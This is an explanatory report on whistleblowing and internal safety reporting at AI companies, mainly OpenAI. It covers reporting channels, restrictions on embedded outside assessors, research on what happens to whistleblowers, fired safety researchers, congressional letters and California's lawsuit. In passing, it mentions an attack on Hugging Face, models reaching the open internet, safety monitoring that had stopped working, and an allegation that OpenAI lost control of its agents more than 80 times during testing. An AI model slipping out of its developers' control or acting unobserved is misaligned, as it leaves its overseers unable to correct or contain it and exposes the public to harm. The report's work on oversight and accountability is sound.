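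OpenAI's policy covers concerns in general, while the one Anthropic has since published covers only those about its Responsible Scaling Policy. A narrow policy can be clearer about who investigates, but an employee may have to work out which policy applies before reporting anything. For example, the two OpenAI employees' worry about monitoring might count as a safety matter, a security matter or a complaint about management.

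OpenAI's hotline accepts anonymous reports, and the internal channel that California's SB 53 requires must do so too. But at any of these companies, the details in an anonymous report can still help identify its author. If only four people ran a test, someone reading a report about its results can narrow the author down to those four.

SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for a decision or give employees an appeal, so they have to look for both in the company's own policy. Without a deadline, neither side can say when the internal process has failed. That makes it hard to apply the Right to Warn letter, which asks companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other processes have failed.

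AIWI's main criticisms of OpenAI's policy concern the independence of the people who handle reports. AIWI found no clear separation between them and the company's lawyers, HR department and executives. OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. A complaint about one of those decisions needs to reach someone who does not report to either man.

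AIWI also noted that OpenAI gives no assurance about legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. If the company's lawyers run an investigation, an employee who later sues might be unable to obtain its findings. Companies have a legitimate reason to want privileged advice, but they could address the criticism by having engineers record the technical facts and lawyers give their advice in separate documents.

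### Speaking to embedded assessors

Outside assessors who work within a company could give employees someone else to tell about safety concerns. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced the first arrangements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The rules about staff are much stricter than Altman's promise suggested.

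Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the rules for Apollo, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

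Under a second rule, which Zvi quotes, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list believes a monitoring system has stopped working, and her managers have ignored her. She finds an Apollo researcher in the canteen.

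- The researcher has to tell OpenAI before hearing the details. Even if he doesn't name her, her managers may guess who it is.
- OpenAI can approve the conversation or refuse it.
- If it approves, and she says the monitor has been off for three weeks, Apollo still needs OpenAI's attestation or its own proof before it can publish that.
- Apollo could look for proof in the monitoring records, if those records fall within the agreed scope.

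The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can misremember or see only part of a system, and a public report that repeats the mistake would be unfair to the company. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, because it removes confidentiality when a worried employee most needs it. OpenAI could protect its secrets by listing forbidden subjects, as Anthropic did for its staff's dealings with METR.

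#### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR before OpenAI dismissed him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised, nobody had a good answer.

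Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also approve many of the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms this for its own team and says the screening can cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons to vet people who will see valuable secrets. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

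OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Zvi thinks the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise but are better than nothing. He points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the subject employees would probably have most to say about.

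By December the dispute also involved the work itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

Transluce has a safeguard that other companies could copy. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access directly to that committee. This way, a concern could reach people with authority over the executives even if it never became public.

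These rules govern what assessors may do. They cannot take away an employee's legal right to make a protected report to the state attorney general, so an OpenAI employee who cannot speak privately with an assessor can still make one.

### A channel that closes cases

In most of the failures above, somebody received the concern, but nobody had to make a decision about it by a particular date. The following steps, synthesized from the cases, would fix that. No AI company is known to follow all of them.

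1. Confirm the report within a working day and restate the concern in a sentence or two that the employee can correct. Anonymous reporters get a case number and a way to exchange messages.
2. Ask when the harm could begin, and set the deadline accordingly. Thirty days may suit a slow problem. If the release is in ten days, the answer has to come before the release.
3. Give the case to someone who understands the technology and is not responsible for the launch date. If the employee may have broken a rule, a different person deals with that in a separate file.
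4. Decide at once whether to restrict the system in the meantime, for example by stopping one test or keeping one model off the internet.
5. Answer in writing. The company can fix the problem, show with evidence that the employee is mistaken, or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, a named executive signs the reasons.
6. Allow one appeal, to board members or an outside expert, with its own short deadline. Tell the employee which external channels the law protects.
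7. Test the fix, ideally with the employee's original example, and close the case only if it works. Reopen it if the fault returns.
8. Tell the board every quarter how many cases are open, how many are overdue, and which risks executives have accepted.

The fifth step would have changed the exchange at OpenAI the most. An executive could still have decided to run the tests without better monitoring, but would have had to sign a statement that the models might misbehave unobserved and that the release date justified the risk. Some executives would sign it, but others would probably pay for better monitoring instead.

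Deadlines would have helped too. OpenAI's internal team saw the models on the open internet by 26 May. Even a 30-day deadline starting that day would have required a decision by 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

A channel like this will also receive reports that are mistaken, trivial or about a colleague's manners, and staff will stop using it if serious warnings have to wait behind many of these. The person who receives reports needs the authority to send minor ones elsewhere within a day or two. When an employee's concern turns out to be wrong, the company should share the evidence as well as the conclusion, because being told only "we looked into it" gives the employee no new reason to be reassured.

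## What happens afterwards to employees and companies

The best data on what happens to whistleblowers come from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 percent, more than auditors or the SEC. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties.

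That figure is based on the employees' own accounts, and the study had no comparison group. Companies caught in a fraud often shrink or go bankrupt, so some of these people would have lost their jobs anyway. The sample also leaves out employees who reported a fraud that never became public. Some of them may have persuaded their managers to stop, and others may have lost their jobs without anyone outside the company noticing.

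Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where claims under the act are common, and 14 percent in industries where such claims were not available.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes more than a million internal reports from US public companies, supplied by a firm that runs hotlines. It compares similar companies that received different numbers of reports. A company one standard deviation above the average, meaning it received more reports than roughly five in six companies, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

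This study suggests that a rise in reports often isn't a sign of trouble, though many managers would read it as one. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because a company whose managers listen to staff may receive more reports and also break fewer laws.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos came closer to isolating a cause in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). They compared US states that raised unemployment benefits with states that did not, and found that higher benefits led to more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator. The higher benefits reduced the income workers would lose if they were fired but did not make workplaces more dangerous, so fear of dismissal had probably kept some employees quiet.

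### How far this applies to AI safety

The finding about fear probably applies to AI companies, where an employee can lose far more than a few months' wages. The other findings are harder to apply to them. Fraud leaves accounts and invoices that an investigator can check, while a warning about an AI model is often a forecast that experts dispute. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of whether an internal channel works for AI safety, because a company can build something dangerous without breaking any law. California's SB 53 also pays no reward to an employee who reports a catastrophic risk.

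AI researchers have an advantage over most of the employees in the fraud study because several companies compete for their skills. But few companies develop frontier AI, and if two or three of them distrust a researcher, that researcher loses much of the job market for frontier work.

No known survey has asked a representative sample of AI company staff about fear of retaliation or trust in internal channels. Such a survey could ask whether people know where to report a danger, whether they have kept a concern to themselves in the past year, and why. An outside body would have to run it, because employees who fear their employer are unlikely to say so on a form the employer can read.

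### Later careers

Several of the best-known people in these disputes went on to prominent positions.

| Employee | How they left | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Whittaker | Left Google in 2019 after alleging retaliation | President of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app |
| Timnit Gebru | Google ended her employment in 2020 | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google dismissed her in 2021 | Joined Hugging Face |
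| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI in 2024 | Leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| Devin Kim | xAI dismissed him in 2025 | President of the Center for AI Safety |

These six people stayed involved in AI after speaking out, and they still influence how others see their former employers. DT Next, for example, quotes Kokotajlo as an expert on OpenAI's security more than two years after he left. But none of the six is known to have taken a research job at another frontier developer. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler joined Anthropic after signing the 2024 open letter, though neither had been through a public dismissal.

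The list is also a biased sample. Reporters follow people who are already well known or whose new jobs make news. Suppose 100 employees lose their jobs after raising concerns, and 30 of them find prominent posts. If the press later covers 80 percent of those 30 and 10 percent of the other 70, the public will read about 24 successes and 7 failures, so 77 percent will appear to have done well when only 30 percent did. Hardly any public information exists, for instance, about the later work of the roughly 50 Google employees who complained to the labour board after the Nimbus protests.

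A person's reputation inside the field can also differ from their reputation outside it. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of passing on its secrets, which he denies. The evaluation organisation METR has since hired him. People there had worked with him on the Hugging Face logs and could judge him for themselves, whereas an employer who knew only of the suspicion might not have hired him.

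### Time, health and legal exposure

A legal claim can last longer than the job it concerns. Trevor Murray lost his job at UBS in 2012 and was still in litigation in 2025. No AI employee's case has lasted that long, and no one in these disputes is known to have published their legal bills.

The little evidence on health comes from other fields. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, a 2019 study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers by van der Velden and colleagues, found that about 85 percent had severe anxiety, depression, distrust, sleeping problems or similar symptoms, and that 48 percent reached clinical levels. Those rates were much higher than in the general population. The sample is very small, and people still in a dispute may be more willing to take part. The study also can't separate the effect of speaking out from the effects of losing a job and fighting a lawsuit.

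An employee who loses their job while on an H-1B visa, the usual US visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Visa status was not publicly a central issue in any of the best-known AI cases, but that may only be because people who depend on a visa are the least willing to go public.

Former employees can also be drawn into lawsuits between other parties. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had criticised its restructuring, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI demanded his communications with former OpenAI employees about SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critic of the company, described a similar demand that also covered journalists and lawmakers.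 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors were behind the groups. If a former employee privately advises a campaign, the company's lawyers may one day ask for the messages.

### What followed for companies

Companies often change something after a public disclosure, but they are usually under several other pressures at the same time. OpenAI's retreat from its exit contracts in 2024 is the clearest case of a disclosure causing a change, because the company acted within days and changed the same clauses that the press had published.

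A second change at OpenAI has a less certain cause. In April 2025 ten former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from moving control of its technology from a non-profit to a for-profit business. The following month OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. The former employees may have influenced the decision, since they wrote to the same two officials. But Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* describes several other pressures. Three Nobel Prize winners backed the letter, a group of labour leaders and non-profits had sent its own petition that month, and Musk was already suing. OpenAI still restructured its business, though not in the form it had first planned.

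#### Inquiries and laws

Disclosures often reach legislators through the press. When Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Sam Altman in 2024, they cited newspaper reports of insiders' warnings in their footnotes. Five other senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also wrote to him that summer. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that Kwon replied that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, and repeated a promise to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research over several years. OpenAI had already made both commitments publicly, so the senators got written confirmation but little new information.

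The link between insiders' warnings and the federal whistleblower bill is fairly strong. Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI about its contracts in August 2024 and introduced the bill nine months later. According to Whistleblower Network News, he thinks AI employees' first-hand knowledge helps Congress understand the technology it is trying to regulate. But disclosures don't guarantee legislation. Congress has not passed the bill, and New York removed the employee protections from its own AI law after the same events.

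In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general sent Congress a letter urging it to regulate large AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), they cited both recent cyber incidents and insiders' warnings about the pace of development. The warnings therefore contributed to the letter, although the attorneys general might have sent it because of the incidents alone.

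#### Recruitment, departures and money

Wiblin argues that companies are afraid of losing staff and recruits when employees object loudly. That may be true, but there is no public data on whether any AI company has found it harder to hire after a dispute of this kind. Departures are also easy to attribute to the wrong cause. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving OpenAI in May 2024, days before Vox revealed the exit contracts, so the revelation can't explain their decisions. Leike said that safety had come second to products.

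The controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts does not seem to have deterred investors. The company was worth roughly $80 billion when the contracts became public, and it reported a value of $300 billion less than a year later. It might have been worth more without the controversy, but any effect was small compared with investors' enthusiasm for AI.

#### Outside assessors

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 worried that the company would use their case as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. So far it has not, and on 16 November it announced four organisations, including METR, as embedded assessors.

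The researchers had asked for such assessors in their letter, but they deserve little of the credit because Altman had made the promise on 12 September, before the dismissals. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also supported its commitments under a White House accord on AI, which the company signed on 29 September. Publicity about the dismissals may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop the plan, but outsiders cannot observe whether it did.

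### The House letter of 29 October 2026

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had been pressing OpenAI since before the dismissals. He first wrote to the company on 10 August about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him mainly to material that was already public, including a conference talk, a blog post and the investigations by METR and Redwood Research. In a follow-up letter, Casar called OpenAI's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning" and set a new deadline of 15 September. His office published the letter together with a similar one to Anthropic.

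When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, he asked, "What are they hiding?" and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Four weeks later, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, describes the main questions and demands:

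- What did Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang share, with whom, and why did that justify dismissal?
- Has OpenAI dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies?
- Will Altman promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information?
- Will OpenAI keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place?

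The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for sharing information with an outside safety group. They also noted OpenAI's position that it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They connected the dismissals to the company's security record by citing the two employees whose warnings about monitoring had gone unheeded before the attack.

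A full answer to the first question would settle much of the dispute over the dismissals. OpenAI could answer without revealing a technical secret by naming the type of document, the recipient and the rule. However, anything it writes to Congress could become evidence if the researchers sue.

The promise about whistleblowers would be harder to give as worded, because "safety information" could include a model's design, which OpenAI has good reason to keep secret from competitors. A narrower promise would cover reports to public authorities and outside assessors, and specify which technical details an employee has to leave out.

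No reply from OpenAI is publicly known. The company could let the deadline pass without breaking any law, because a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. Only a committee or the full House can compel a company to produce documents or testimony. The assessors it announced three days after the deadline partly address the demand for independent oversight, but they do not answer the questions about the dismissals.

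### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The case appears to rest mostly on evidence that did not come from employees. The state's most striking allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). NPR adds that the state drew on published reports, including OpenAI's disclosures. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack would have come to light without an insider.

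The dismissals also could not have prompted the case, because Bonta had announced his formal investigation in September and had served his subpoena by 1 October, the day the dismissals became public.

In its suit, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If the case goes to trial, the state could question current and former staff under oath about what they reported and how managers responded. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

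*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. This may be the safest way for OpenAI employees in California to report concerns, because state law protects many reports to the attorney general.

### Whether the dismissals silenced others

The dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid. In their letter, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, they wrote that until the week of the dismissals staff had disagreed openly and the company had encouraged them to draw on outside experts. Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were afraid of "raising safety concerns" and of talking to third parties. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their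 dismissals in open letter*, Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

These reports are plausible but second-hand. They come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and the colleagues who contacted them were probably the ones who sympathised most. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often very critically. Both could be true if employees still argue freely inside the company but have become wary of talking to outsiders.

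OpenAI presumably wanted the dismissals to deter leaks of secrets, such as an employee sending a model's design to a friend. But the dismissals do harm if they also lead employees to withhold things they are allowed to say, such as an honest answer to an auditor's question.

#### The employees who kept talking

Staff at AI companies have continued to criticise their employers in public, and companies can point to this as evidence against a chilling effect. But most of the best examples date from before October 2026, so they can't show what effect these dismissals had. They include the July petition for a slower pace and the September posts by Anthropic employees, which also concern a different company.

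Joshua Achiam criticized OpenAI even earlier, in October 2025, when he was its head of mission alignment. He publicly objected to the company's subpoenas to advocacy groups and, according to The Decoder, called speaking out "possibly a risk to my whole career". Employees may speak publicly even when they are afraid, and those who stay silent leave no record, so public criticism can't show that nobody is afraid.

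David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI came closer to the dismissals. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based partly on the news agency AFP, places it in about the same week. But he criticised the company's approach to risk as he left, when it could no longer dismiss him. The two employees who told the New York Times that their warnings had been ignored did so anonymously. If critics increasingly leave or hide their names, a chilling effect may be changing how people speak out without silencing them.

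#### What would show a chilling effect

Better evidence would compare behaviour before and after the dismissals, and compare OpenAI with companies that had no such episode.

| Measure | What would suggest a chill | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports made inside OpenAI | A fall after October 2026 that other companies did not see | No public figures |
| Share of those reports made anonymously | A sharp rise | No public figures |
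| Conversations with outside evaluators | Staff decline meetings or answer less fully than before | Korbak's account of what colleagues told him |
| Names on open letters | More signatories withhold their names than in July 2026, when almost a quarter did | No comparable later letter from OpenAI staff is known |
| Reports to California's attorney general | Fewer reports from OpenAI staff | The duty to publish anonymised information begins in January 2027 |

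None of these measures is enough alone. Internal reports might fall because OpenAI has fixed the problems staff used to complain about, or rise because more incidents have occurred. The attorney general's figures may not identify the company. There are also no earlier years to compare them with, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

The embedded assessors are best placed to find out, at least where they can interview staff. They could ask employees whether they have held back a concern since October and, if so, whether they would have raised it a year earlier. OpenAI's rules would make the answers less reliable, because Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees the company has approved, and the most frightened employees are unlikely to volunteer. OpenAI could get a better answer by letting an outside organisation survey all its safety staff anonymously and publish the results.
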